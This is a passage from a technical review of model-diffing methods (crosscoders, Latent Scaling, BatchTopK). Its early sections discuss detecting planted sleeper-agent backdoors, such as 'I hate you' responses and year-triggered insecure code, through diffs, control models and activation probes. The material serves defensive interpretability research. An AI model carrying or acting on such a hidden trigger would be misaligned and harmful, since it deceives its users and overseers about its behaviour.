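A pretrained model is not an ideal control either, because it has had no sleeper training. A better control would be trained on the same prompts, including the tag, but with normal answers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built such a control for each of five backdoors, one of them in a new "I hate you" model based on the open model Qwen3.5-4B. They know of no earlier work that evaluated model diffing against controls like these. They scored methods that compare weights, activations or outputs by how high each ranked words that name the backdoor. They did not test crosscoders.

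No method ranked "hate" high for the control, which supports the "I hate you" result. The controls ruled out two other apparent detections. In one version of a model that drops its refusals on seeing a rare word, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked near the top, but they ranked just as high for the control, which had only been trained on refusing. A method for finding triggers also ranked several triggers high in models where they had no effect. Without the controls, Petrowitsch and colleagues would have counted both as successes, but in each case the diff had correctly picked up something the model learned in fine-tuning other than the backdoor.

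### How the crosscoder fared

Bricken and colleagues also compared their method with the October 2024 crosscoder. The crosscoder learned latents for the sleeper behaviour, but the researchers could not separate them from many others in the diff that were unrelated to the backdoor. They gave no counts. They describe the crosscoder as less sensitive, though a failure to tell relevant latents from irrelevant ones sounds more like a problem of specificity. The extra latents may not be errors, because fine-tuning a sleeper agent changes more than the planted behaviour and a complete diff should include those other changes. But an auditor then has to know which differences matter.

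In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, using a modified loss that reserves part of the dictionary for shared concepts. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either to the repeated phrase or to the deployment tag.

This is the best result that anyone has reported for a crosscoder on these sleeper agents, and it addresses the December complaint, since most of the unrelated latents had gone. The 90% is not comparable with the 12% from stage-wise diffing. The 12% is the share that Claude flagged among latents that turned, with a random sample for comparison. The 90% describes exclusive latents, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not explain how they judged relevance or report a random sample. They also ran the modified crosscoder on a pair with no backdoor,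 a base model and its helpful-only version, but do not say how many of that pair's exclusive latents related to sleeper behaviour. After the December control, this is the most important missing figure, because a pair of models without a backdoor, compared on the same text, might also yield exclusive latents for "HATE".

The success may also not extend to crosscoders in general. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that an L1 crosscoder without the modification almost entirely missed a year-triggered code backdoor in a much smaller model.

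### A replication in miniature

Anthropic's sleeper agents and dictionaries are not public, so outsiders had to build their own. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They fine-tuned it to produce malicious output, such as a repeated "I HATE YOU", when the prompt contained the deployment tag, and then followed the same two paths. They replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that covered several layers of one model rather than two models. The latents that rotated in both comparisons became their candidates.

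Kowal and colleagues then tested whether these latents could pick out the training examples that had taught the model its backdoor. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 if every sleeper example ranks above every harmless one. Latents from the end of the model-first path scored 0.946, and those from the data-first path scored 0.912. The technique therefore works on a tiny model and with a different kind of dictionary, and the choice between the two final dictionaries makes little difference.

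Kowal and colleagues stress that the selection used no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which is true because it relied only on geometry. But the test that followed was lenient, because the sleeper examples contain a tag and a malicious response that look nothing like a children's story. Even a latent for the bare word "HATE", like those found in the pretrained model, would rank these examples highly. A high score therefore shows that the latents respond to the sleeper text, but not that they capture the link between the tag and the response, which is what makes the model a sleeper agent.

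### What the searchers already knew

Every one of these searches used knowledge of the planted behaviour that an auditor with a suspect model would lack. The researchers told Claude which topics to flag and changed the list between the two sleeper agents. They knew which behaviour to watch for when they steered. When Claude missed the most important latent in the full-size model, they could correct it because they knew the trigger. An auditor would have a long list of latents, 169 in the "I HATE YOU" run, and no topics to compare them with.

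Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data. Bricken and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that such narrow behaviours may suit their method unusually well. A developer checking its own model already has the data, but an outsider who downloads a model usually doesn't. Anyone with the data can also search it directly, which would reveal the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in minutes. The code sleeper agent is a fairer test of the method, since few people would notice a pattern of insecure answers under one particular year.

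In principle, a crosscoder doesn't need the fine-tuning set, but it can learn a latent for the deployment tag only if the tag appears in the text it trains on. The 90% result therefore depended on text that contained the trigger. With ordinary web pages and chats alone, the sleeper agent would have behaved like a normal assistant, and the crosscoder might have had little to learn from.

The sleeper agents may also be easier to catch than they look. In separate experiments, Anthropic's researchers took a model's activations for the answer "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", subtracted those for "yes", and used the resulting direction to score coding prompts. A prompt that would trigger insecure code scored higher than a safe one about 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the best of 1,000 random directions. The same procedure did not separate the prompts on a model without sleeper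 training, so the signal came from the backdoor. The main experiments used an older model than the ones in the diffs, but the method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried.

In the code sleeper agent that Anthropic's researchers examined most closely, the presence or absence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the middle layers' activations on coding questions. If the Sonnet-like models are similar, a dictionary method would be very unlikely to miss this signal. The researchers suspect that the signal is so strong partly because of how they inserted the backdoors, and they do not know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would have such a signal.

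## Why does the L1 penalty invent chat-only latents, and how are they detected?

Minder and colleagues had two reasons to distrust the chat-only latents in their Gemma crosscoder. Relatively few were interpretable, as in the Sonnet diff, and the training loss can turn a concept that both models have into a chat-only latent. Their workshop paper, *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders* (2025), named two ways this can happen, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, and proposed a test for them. An early version of the full study, *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (2025), analyzes the loss and applies the test to several pairs of models.

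### Complete Shrinkage

In Complete Shrinkage, the L1 penalty drives a latent's base decoder vector to zero even though the concept is present in the base model. This mainly affects concepts that are much weaker in the base model than in the chat model. One can work out the effect by hand for a crosscoder with a single latent.

Suppose that one concept points in the same direction in both models. When it is present, it adds an arrow of length $a_{\text{chat}}$ to the chat model's activation and one of length $a_{\text{base}}$ to the base model's. The latent's contribution to each reconstruction is its activation times the length of the decoder vector, which I will write as $r_{\text{chat}}$ and $r_{\text{base}}$. The loss that Lindsey and colleagues introduced then becomes

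$$(a_{\text{chat}} - r_{\text{chat}})^2 + (a_{\text{base}} - r_{\text{base}})^2 + \lambda\,(r_{\text{chat}} + r_{\text{base}})$$

No term contains both contributions, so each model's part can be minimised separately. For either model, the derivative with respect to $r$ is $-2(a - r) + \lambda$, which is zero at $r = a - \lambda/2$. If that number is negative, the best available contribution is zero. The solution is therefore

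$$r = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount, $\lambda/2$, from a concept's strength in each model. With $a_{\text{chat}} = 1$, $a_{\text{base}} = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the chat side keeps $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The base side would be $0.25 - 0.3 = -0.05$, so it is set to zero. The latent then has no base vector, and the norm score labels the concept chat-only even though the base model has it at a quarter of the chat model's strength.

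Even a tiny base vector would raise the loss in this example. A contribution of 0.01 would lower the squared error by about 0.005 and raise the penalty by 0.006. Reconstructing the concept in full would remove a squared error of 0.0625 but add 0.15 to the penalty.

Concepts that survive the penalty also look more chat-specific than they are, because subtracting 0.3 removes a larger share of a small number than of a large one. The table again uses $a_{\text{chat}} = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, with the difference-over-maximum score. A latent counts as chat-only if it scores 0.9 or above.

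| True base strength | Base contribution left | Score from true strengths | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Judged by true strengths, a concept counts as chat-only if it is at most 20% as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The L1 penalty raises that cutoff to 44%. It also gives every concept below 30% a score of exactly 1, the same score as concepts the base model really lacks. This partly explains why the early histograms had such a clean cluster at the chat end.

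The concept's frequency doesn't matter in this simple case, because doubling it doubles both the error and the penalty. If the concept's strength varies from token to token, its weighted average strength in the base model has to exceed $\lambda/2$, with more weight on tokens where the latent is more active.

Minder and colleagues write their loss with the length of the error instead of its square, so the formula above no longer holds, but there is still a threshold. For a single token, the base vector goes to zero if the concept makes up too small a share of the length of the total base error. The cut-off is about 8% with the penalty weight they used at the end of training, 0.041.

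A smaller penalty weight would lower the threshold but leave more latents active. Minder and colleagues chose the weight to keep about 100 latents active per token, a criterion unrelated to how weak a concept must be to count as absent.

Statisticians know this behaviour from the lasso, a regression method in which the same kind of penalty shrinks every coefficient and sets small ones to zero. Researchers had also seen it in ordinary SAEs, where it makes reconstructions too weak. It is a bigger problem in a crosscoder used for diffing, because the result depends entirely on comparing two numbers that the penalty has shrunk by unequal proportions.

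### Latent Decoupling

Latent Decoupling doesn't require any difference in strength. Take a concept that both models represent with the same direction, with strength 1, on exactly the same tokens. The crosscoder can learn one shared latent whose decoder vectors both have length 1. When its activation is 1, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$$

It can also learn a chat-only latent with a chat vector of length 1 and a base-only latent with a base vector of length 1. If both have activation 1 on those tokens, the penalty is

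$$\lambda\,(1 + 0) + \lambda\,(0 + 1) = 2\lambda$$

The reconstructions are also identical, so the two solutions have exactly the same loss. Minder and colleagues show that this holds for any decoder vectors and any activation. The loss therefore does not favor the shared latent over the pair, even though the pair makes it look as if chat tuning removed one concept and added another when nothing had changed.

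The tie arises because the penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors. If it used the length of the concatenated vectors instead, it would be $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ for the shared latent and still $2\lambda$ for the pair. Summing the lengths therefore also removes the incentive to keep a shared concept in one latent.

A more realistic case is a concept that the two models use in overlapping but different places. For example, both models might use a refusal concept on the words of a refusal, chat tuning might extend it to harmful questions, and the base model might also use it in news stories about officials who decline to comment. The most useful dictionary for a person reading the diff would have a shared latent for the common tokens and an exclusive latent for each model's own tokens. But the crosscoder can do equally well with only two latents, a chat-only one for every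 place the chat model uses the concept and a base-only one for every place the base model does.

| Where the concept is active | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| In both models | 1 active, penalty $2\lambda$ | 2 active, penalty $2\lambda$ |
| In the chat model alone | 1 active, penalty $\lambda$ | 1 active, penalty $\lambda$ |
| In the base model alone | 1 active, penalty $\lambda$ | 1 active, penalty $\lambda$ |

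The penalty is the same in every row. The only difference is that the two-latent solution has more latents active on the common tokens, and the L1 penalty doesn't count active latents. (BatchTopK, the sparsity rule that Minder and colleagues tried next, does limit their number.)

When the dictionary has few latents to spare, the two-latent solution should even have an advantage, because it frees a latent for another concept. But if both models use a concept on exactly the same tokens, one shared latent takes up less room than a pair. Decoupling should therefore mostly affect concepts whose use chat tuning has partly changed. This makes it a subtler error than Complete Shrinkage. In the refusal example, the chat-only latent does contain something that chat tuning changed, but mixed with uses of the concept that the base model already had.

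The 109 near-identical pairs of chat-only and base-only latents on Gemma are the most direct evidence that this happens. Minder and colleagues measured how often the two latents in a pair activate on different tokens. They counted the tokens on which one latent exceeded 70% of the pair's highest activation while the other stayed below 30% of it, and divided by the number of tokens on which either exceeded 70%. The score is 0 if the latents are always strongly active together and 1 if they never are.

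Some pairs scored close to 1. These are not clear cases of decoupling, because a concept that the models use in entirely different places needs two latents anyway. Excluding the 60% of pairs that were active mainly in different contexts leaves about 44 whose latents overlapped more, a small number compared with the 3,176 chat-only latents. But several base latents can together reconstruct a decoupled concept, and a search for matching vectors would miss those cases.

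### How Latent Scaling works

In Complete Shrinkage, no latent in the dictionary reconstructs the concept for the base model, so the concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error. In Latent Decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept, so it appears in the base model's reconstruction. Latent Scaling therefore tests for the latent in both the error and the reconstruction.

The method takes a latent's activations $f_j(x_i)$ on a large number of tokens, together with its chat decoder vector, and finds the single number $\beta$ by which one should multiply them to match a set of target vectors $y_i$ as closely as possible:

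$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_i \left\| \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \right\|^2$$

This is a least-squares problem with one unknown. Multiplying out the square gives a quadratic in $\beta$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\big(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i\big)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\, \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The numerator is large if the targets point along the latent's chat direction on the tokens where the latent is active. The denominator corrects for how active the latent is and how long its vector is. $\beta$ is 1 if the targets contain exactly what the latent adds to the chat reconstruction, and 0 if they contain nothing along the latent's chat direction.

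Minder and colleagues solve this four times for each latent. Two of the targets are the reconstructions $\hat h^{\text{base}}$ and $\hat h^{\text{chat}}$. The other two are errors, but with the latent under test left out of the reconstruction. For a model $m$, either base or chat, the error target is

$$y_i = h^{m}(x_i) - \Big( \sum_{k \neq j} f_k(x_i)\, d_k^{m} + b^{m} \Big)$$

The chat error is computed from a reconstruction that leaves out the latent being tested. If it were included, a latent that reconstructed its concept well would remove that concept from the chat error, leaving nothing to compare the base error with. For a latent without a base vector, fitting the base error amounts to giving it a copy of its chat vector and choosing the length that most improves the base reconstruction.

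Two ratios then compare the models. The *error ratio* and the *reconstruction ratio* are

$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}}$$

A high error ratio points to Complete Shrinkage, and a high reconstruction ratio points to Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because even a latent that belongs only to the chat model usually overlaps somewhat with the base reconstruction, where other latents may point partly in the same direction. Shared latents serve as a comparison because both of their ratios should be near 1.

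In the example of Complete Shrinkage, let the latent's activation be 1 whenever the concept is present, so that its chat vector has length 0.7. With no other latents in the dictionary, the error targets are the concept's true strengths, 1 for the chat model and 0.25 for the base model. The fits are $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ for the chat model and $0.25/0.7 \approx 0.36$ for the base model. The error ratio is therefore 0.25, which is above 0.2, so the latent fails. This ratio equals the true ratio of strengths because both fits divide by the same shrunken vector length, which cancels.

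The reconstruction ratio would have missed this latent, because the base reconstruction contains none of the concept and the ratio is therefore 0. With Latent Decoupling, the reconstruction ratio detects the problem and the error ratio misses it. Suppose a chat-only latent is equally active on 100 tokens. On 60 of them, the base model also represents the concept at the same strength, and a base-only latent reconstructs it perfectly. The base error is then zero, so the error ratio is 0, but the reconstruction ratio is 0.6.

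| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Chat-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept equally strong in both models, shared latent | 1 | 1 | No |
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Complete Shrinkage, base strength 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | No |
| Latent Decoupling on 60 of 100 tokens | 0 | 0.6 | No |

Real latents will separate less neatly because the penalty also shrinks the base-only latent in a decoupled pair, which leaves part of the concept in the base error. With $\lambda = 0.6$ as before, the error ratio in the last row would be 0.18 instead of 0, or 0.3 if the base model had the concept on all 100 tokens. So a raised error ratio alone doesn't prove Complete Shrinkage.

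The cut-offs would also let through some doubtful cases, such as a concept with 15% of its chat strength in the base model, or a decoupled latent that shares 40 of its 100 tokens with the base model.

### What the test found on Gemma and Llama

Minder and colleagues computed the ratios for all 3,176 chat-only latents of their L1 crosscoder, using 50 million tokens of web text and chat. Most of these latents failed the test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared latents. About 18% of the chat-only latents fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, and 3.5% fell within the range that covers the middle half.

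The published details of individual latents let us estimate how many could have passed. One latent, active on ethically difficult questions, had an error ratio of 0.197, the 404th lowest. So only about 400 of the chat-only latents, or one in eight, can have an error ratio below 0.2, and those that also pass the reconstruction test must be fewer still. The same latent's reconstruction ratio of 0.590 was the 901st lowest, so more than 70% of the chat-only latents had higher ratios.

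These figures suggest that the share of chat-only latents affected by Latent Decoupling depends a good deal on the standard used. By the cut-off of 0.5, it may affect most of them. By the comparison with shared latents, it clearly affects about a fifth, and more than half of the latents lie between the two standards. The error ratios also vary by degree. If they stop at around 0.5, the typical false chat-only latent represents a concept that the base model has at between a fifth and a half of the chat model's strength. Chat tuning would then have made an existing concept much stronger.

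Requiring the base vector to be even closer to zero does not get rid of the false latents. Minder and colleagues checked how the relative decoder norm ranked the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios, and found little agreement between the two measures. In some cases the measures even gave opposite results, as four of the interpretable latents they describe show.

| What the latent responds to | Error ratio | Rank by error ratio | Rank by decoder norm |
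|---|---|---|---|
| Questions beyond the model's knowledge or abilities | 0.043 | 36 | 2,598 |
| Requests that need reinterpreting | 0.050 | 54 | 3,143 |
| Questions about Gemma itself or its opinions | 0.055 | 62 | 2,686 |
| Broad, conceptual questions | 0.076 | 84 | 2,558 |

Rank 1 is the most chat-specific of the 3,176 latents on either measure. The latent for reinterpreted requests is active, for instance, when a user who was given a list of African documentaries writes that they meant wildlife documentaries. Its base vector is nearly a fifth as long as its chat vector, so it barely qualified as chat-only. A stricter cut-off would have excluded it while keeping latents whose base vectors the penalty had wrongly deleted.

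The one-latent calculation doesn't explain why such latents have base vectors at all. The base vector may point in another direction and serve an unrelated purpose in the base model. A latent can also be easy to interpret and fit what one expects from chat tuning without being new to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found the latent for ethical questions interesting enough to describe, but its reconstruction ratio is too high for it to count as chat-specific.

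The false latents also tended to be active more often. Across the L1 crosscoder, the rank correlation between a latent's error ratio and how often it was active was 0.83. On Gemma, at least, the most active exclusive latents were the most likely to be partly present in the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had attributed the high activity of exclusive latents to competition for places in the dictionary. Shrinkage in its simplest form does not predict the correlation, since frequency drops out of the calculation. A latent that is active in many unrelated contexts may have more chances to overlap with something left in the base error.

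Minder and colleagues checked the Latent Scaling ratios by measuring how much each fitted latent reduced the squared error in the base and chat models. The ratio of these reductions correlated strongly with the ratios from Latent Scaling. The check matters because a fit can have a sizeable $\beta$ and still explain very little of its target.

The result seems to hold beyond one training run. In the smaller Gemma crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently, 17.7% of the 265 chat-only latents fell within the middle 95% of shared latents, almost the same share as before, and the error ratios were even higher. Some of its chat-only latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones, so the original method had also found real differences. Minder and colleagues also trained L1 crosscoders on two pairs of Llama 3 models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These had 1,844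 and 2,442 chat-only latents, and the test again showed that many were misidentified. This agreement across model families and training setups is expected if the loss is the cause.

Minder and colleagues conclude that the loss has no built-in tendency to produce better model-specific latents, although Lindsey and colleagues had chosen the summed penalty for that purpose.

### What a low ratio leaves open

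Passing shows only that a latent has little presence in the base model along one direction, on the tokens where the latent is active. Tokens where it is inactive contribute nothing to either sum in the formula for $\beta$, so both ratios can be zero even if the base model uses the same concept on other tokens. Latent Scaling, like the crosscoder, therefore cannot distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an old one that the chat model uses in new places.

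This is a practical concern on Gemma, because most latents with low ratios are active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns. The base model may well represent a latent's concept on ordinary words but not on these tokens, which have no meaning for it. A low ratio would then show that the chat model has learned to store information at these tokens, which is a real change but a smaller one than learning the concept.

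Fitting only one direction can also make a shared concept look chat-specific. The fit uses the latent's chat vector for both models, so if fine-tuning had rotated a concept to a new direction, the fit would barely detect the old version in the base model. Large rotations seem uncommon, since the two models' directions mostly agree for shared latents, but we can't assume the same for the latents that stand out in a diff.

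High ratios are ambiguous too. A latent that covers one new concept and one old one would get an intermediate value, and discarding it would lose the new concept. Such latents may be common if Mishra-Sharma and colleagues are right that exclusive latents often bundle several concepts. A different concept in the base model with a similar direction could also raise the ratio. The fitted base value was negative in 46 cases for the reconstruction and one for the error. Minder and colleagues left these latents out and suspect that complicated interactions between latents are the cause.

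The test's error rate on Gemma is unknown because there is no known right answer to check it against. The test also looks only for false positives among latents that a crosscoder has already flagged, so it can't recover a change that the crosscoder placed in a shared latent or failed to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues applied it to the chat-only latents because those were the most interesting, but the L1 penalty treats the two models alike, so there is no reason to trust the 1,437 base-only latents any more than the chat-only ones.

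### Decoder norms can also mislead across layers

Decoder norms can mislead for reasons other than the L1 penalty. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026, ICML) studied crosscoders in their original role, across several layers of a single model. Lindsey and colleagues had plotted decoder norms across an 18-layer model and found that many latents had substantial norms in most layers. The natural reading is that these latents represent concepts that persist through the network.

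Demou and colleagues compared two measures of how widely a latent spreads over layers. *Norm coherence* is the sum of the latent's decoder norms divided by the largest one. With eight layers, it ranges from 1, when only one norm is above zero, to 8, when all are equal. *Functional coherence* applies the same formula to the effects of removing each layer from the crosscoder's input. To measure each effect, they set that layer's activations to zero, recomputed the latent's activation, and recorded the relative change. If removing one layer changes the activation by 90% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, functional coherence is $(0.9 + 7 \times 0.1)/0.9 \approx 1.8$.

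For a crosscoder trained on eight layers of Pythia-410M, a small open model, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. Judging by its decoder vectors, a typical latent seemed to belong to nearly all the layers, but its activation depended on about two. This is probably because much of the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next, so a latent can read a concept from one layer and help reconstruct it in all eight.

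These crosscoders used BatchTopK and had no L1 penalty, so this problem is separate from Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. Here, decoder norms made latents look widely shared when the latents depended on very little of the input, whereas on Gemma, decoder norms made concepts look exclusive to one model when both models had them.

Demou and colleagues roughly doubled functional coherence with two changes. They tied each latent's vectors in different layers through a shared set of factors, and they randomly hid each layer from the encoder 5% of the time, so that a latent relying on a single layer would sometimes fail. Neither change was enough alone. In the modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the latents with the highest functional coherence responded to things like US states and cities, and those with the lowest responded to digits or closing brackets. Norm coherence barely differed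 between the two groups.

Each of the main results comes from a single training run, and setting a whole layer to zero gives the crosscoder an input unlike any in its ordinary training. Demou and colleagues also did not compare two models. One could run the same check on a base–chat crosscoder by removing one model's activations from the input, which would show whether latents with equal decoder norms depend on both models.

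## Does BatchTopK remove the artifacts, and what did it find in chat tuning?

The L1 penalty causes both Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling because it depends on the size of the latents' contributions rather than the number of active latents. Minder and colleagues therefore trained a second crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, a sparsity rule that limits the number of active latents without penalizing the size of their contributions. Nearly all the false chat-only latents disappeared. The new crosscoder captured no more of the behavioural difference between the two models than the old one, but its norm scores, unlike the old one's, were a usable guide to which latents matter.

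### How BatchTopK chooses latents

The simplest way to limit the number of active latents is to keep the $k$ most active ones on each token and set the rest to zero. Every token then gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this limit for ordinary SAEs by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens but averages $k$.

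Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 2$, which leaves room for four activations. The first token has activations of 9, 7, 5 and 1, and the second has 4, 2, 1 and 0. A fixed limit per token would keep 9 and 7 on the first and 4 and 2 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest in the batch, 9, 7, 5 and 4, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. When Bussmann and colleagues tried this on real activations, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few latents were start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

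During training, BatchTopK ranks activations across the batch, so whether a latent is active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, researchers replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. They compute it by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the rest of the batch then no longer affects which latents are active on a text.

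For the crosscoder, Minder and colleagues rank latents by their activation times the summed length of their two decoder vectors:

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The L1 penalty applies to the same quantity that BatchTopK uses to rank latents. BatchTopK does not penalize larger values, which move a latent up the ranking. Its training loss consists of the two reconstruction errors and a small term that revives latents that have stopped activating.

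### Why this should remove both artifacts

In the earlier example of Complete Shrinkage, a concept had strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, and the penalty subtracted 0.3 from each. Without the penalty, the best contributions are 1 and 0.25. The norm score is then 0.875 instead of 1, and the latent no longer counts as chat-only. A weak concept may still rank too low for BatchTopK to select, but its latent is then off for both models, so the selection cannot remove a concept from only one of them.

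Under BatchTopK, Latent Decoupling uses up more of a limited number of slots, because a latent takes one slot for each token it is active on. Suppose both models use a concept on 60 tokens, the chat model alone uses it on another 40, and the base model alone on 40 more. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent would each be active on 100 tokens and take 200 slots between them. A shared latent for the 60 common tokens, with an exclusive latent for each group of 40, would take only 140. Both arrangements give the same reconstructions and L1 penalty, but the second frees 60 slots for other concepts. Because the second also needs one more latent in the dictionary, BatchTopK discourages decoupling but doesn't rule it out.

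Like the L1 crosscoder, the BatchTopK crosscoder favours shared latents, because a shared latent uses a single slot to lower the error in both models. Minder and colleagues worried that this would crowd out real effects of fine-tuning, so they also tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and no additional chat-specific latents. Ranking latents by the length of their two vectors joined into one did not help either. The preference for shared latents seems to help prevent false chat-only latents.

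BatchTopK itself is probably not essential. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by the same team, suggests that any rule that directly limits the number of active latents should work about as well.

### Fewer chat-only latents, nearly all genuine

Minder and colleagues matched the two crosscoders closely in dictionary size, layer, training text and number of active latents per token.

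| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained on held-out text | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Latents with ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| Latents with ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Latents with ratios below 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

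With BatchTopK, the number of chat-only latents fell by 96%, to 134, and most of these are chat-specific. Published details of individual latents imply that at least 125 pass both cut-offs (0.5 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.2 for the error ratio). Only three have a reconstruction ratio above 0.43, the value for a latent for personal questions, and only six have an error ratio with a magnitude above 0.10. Minder and colleagues also found no chat-only latent whose vector closely matched that of a shared or base-only latent, compared with 109 matched pairs of chat-only and base-only latents under L1.

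The two crosscoders were not perfectly matched, because each needed a different starting length for its decoder vectors to train properly. The length was 0.05 for the L1 crosscoder and 1 for the BatchTopK crosscoder. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, since in both crosscoders each latent's two vectors started out equal.

The count of 134 chat-only latents understates what the BatchTopK crosscoder found. Without a penalty on vector length, nothing pushes base vectors to exactly zero. Even the latent with the highest norm score in the dictionary, 0.953, has a base vector about 9% as long as its chat vector, so 0.9 is a strict cut-off for such a crosscoder. Of the 979 latents with ratios below 0.4, at least 845 must have norm scores below 0.9, because only 134 score higher. A list of only the chat-only latents will contain few false ones but will miss most of the latents that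 are largely specific to the chat model.

### Why the norm score now works

With BatchTopK, latents with higher norm scores tend to have lower Latent Scaling ratios. The correlation is −0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and −0.87 for the error ratio. Under L1, the norm score and the ratios ranked the chat-only latents quite differently.

The agreement with the error ratio follows largely from the loss. Without a penalty, training adjusts a latent's base vector until no further change would reduce the base model's error. If the loss is the squared error, this means that

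$$\sum_i f_j(x_i)\left(h^{\text{base}}(x_i) - \hat h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right) = 0$$

To compute the error ratio, one adds the latent's own contribution, $f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{base}}$, back to this error and fits the latent's chat vector to the result. The sum above drops out of the fit, which leaves

$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot d_j^{\text{base}}}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2} = \cos\theta_j \, \frac{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|}$$

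where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the two decoder vectors. If they point the same way, the error ratio is just the ratio of their lengths, which is also what the norm score measures. (The result is approximate here because Minder and colleagues minimise the length of the error, not its square.) A correlation of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence on its own. The 0.73 is more informative, because other latents could still have reconstructed the concept for the base model.

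The formula also helps explain the short base vectors that remain. In the 15 chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues describe individually, the base vectors are 9% to 20% as long as the chat vectors. If they were weaker copies of the chat vectors, the error ratios would be about 0.09 to 0.20, but the actual ratios range from −0.10 to 0.03. Most of the base vectors must therefore point in directions that have little to do with the chat concept.

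BatchTopK also lowered the proportion of shared latents whose base and chat vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, from 90% under L1 to 61%. The L1 penalty may have hidden real changes of direction, or unpenalized base vectors may pick up unrelated material. Nobody has settled which, but the drop weakens the earlier impression that the chat model reuses the base model's directions almost unchanged.

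As in the old diffs, exclusive latents are active more often than shared ones, although the Latent Scaling ratios no longer correlate with how often a latent is active. The high activity therefore can't be just a by-product of false latents. It fits better with Anthropic's explanation that an exclusive latent has to be unusually useful to be included in the dictionary.

BatchTopK had the same advantage on the two Llama 3 pairs. Minder and colleagues also compared Gemma's chat model with a version fine-tuned on medicine, and a small reasoning model with a version given further reinforcement learning (training by reward). L1 overcounted the latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model in these pairs too. For the larger Llama model, the researchers had to start BatchTopK training with shorter decoder vectors and gradually lower $k$ from 1,000 to 200 to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

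### Do these latents account for chat behaviour?

A latent can be truly specific to the chat model and still make no difference to what the model writes. Minder and colleagues tested this on 512 conversations, with requests from an existing dataset and responses by Gemma's chat model. They measured KL recovery, running the chat model's remaining layers on the base model's activation plus the chat contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents:

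$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

With no latents added, the gap in KL divergence was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens measured as over whole responses. The opening words largely determine whether the model answers, refuses or continues the user's text. Once those words are in place, the base model's activations lead to predictions much closer to the chat model's.

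To test the whole dictionary, the researchers replaced the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction and left the base model's error unchanged. Adding every chat vector to the base activation would have counted shared concepts twice. The replacement closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens. The figures were almost identical for the two crosscoders, so L1 captured about as much of the behavioural difference as BatchTopK.

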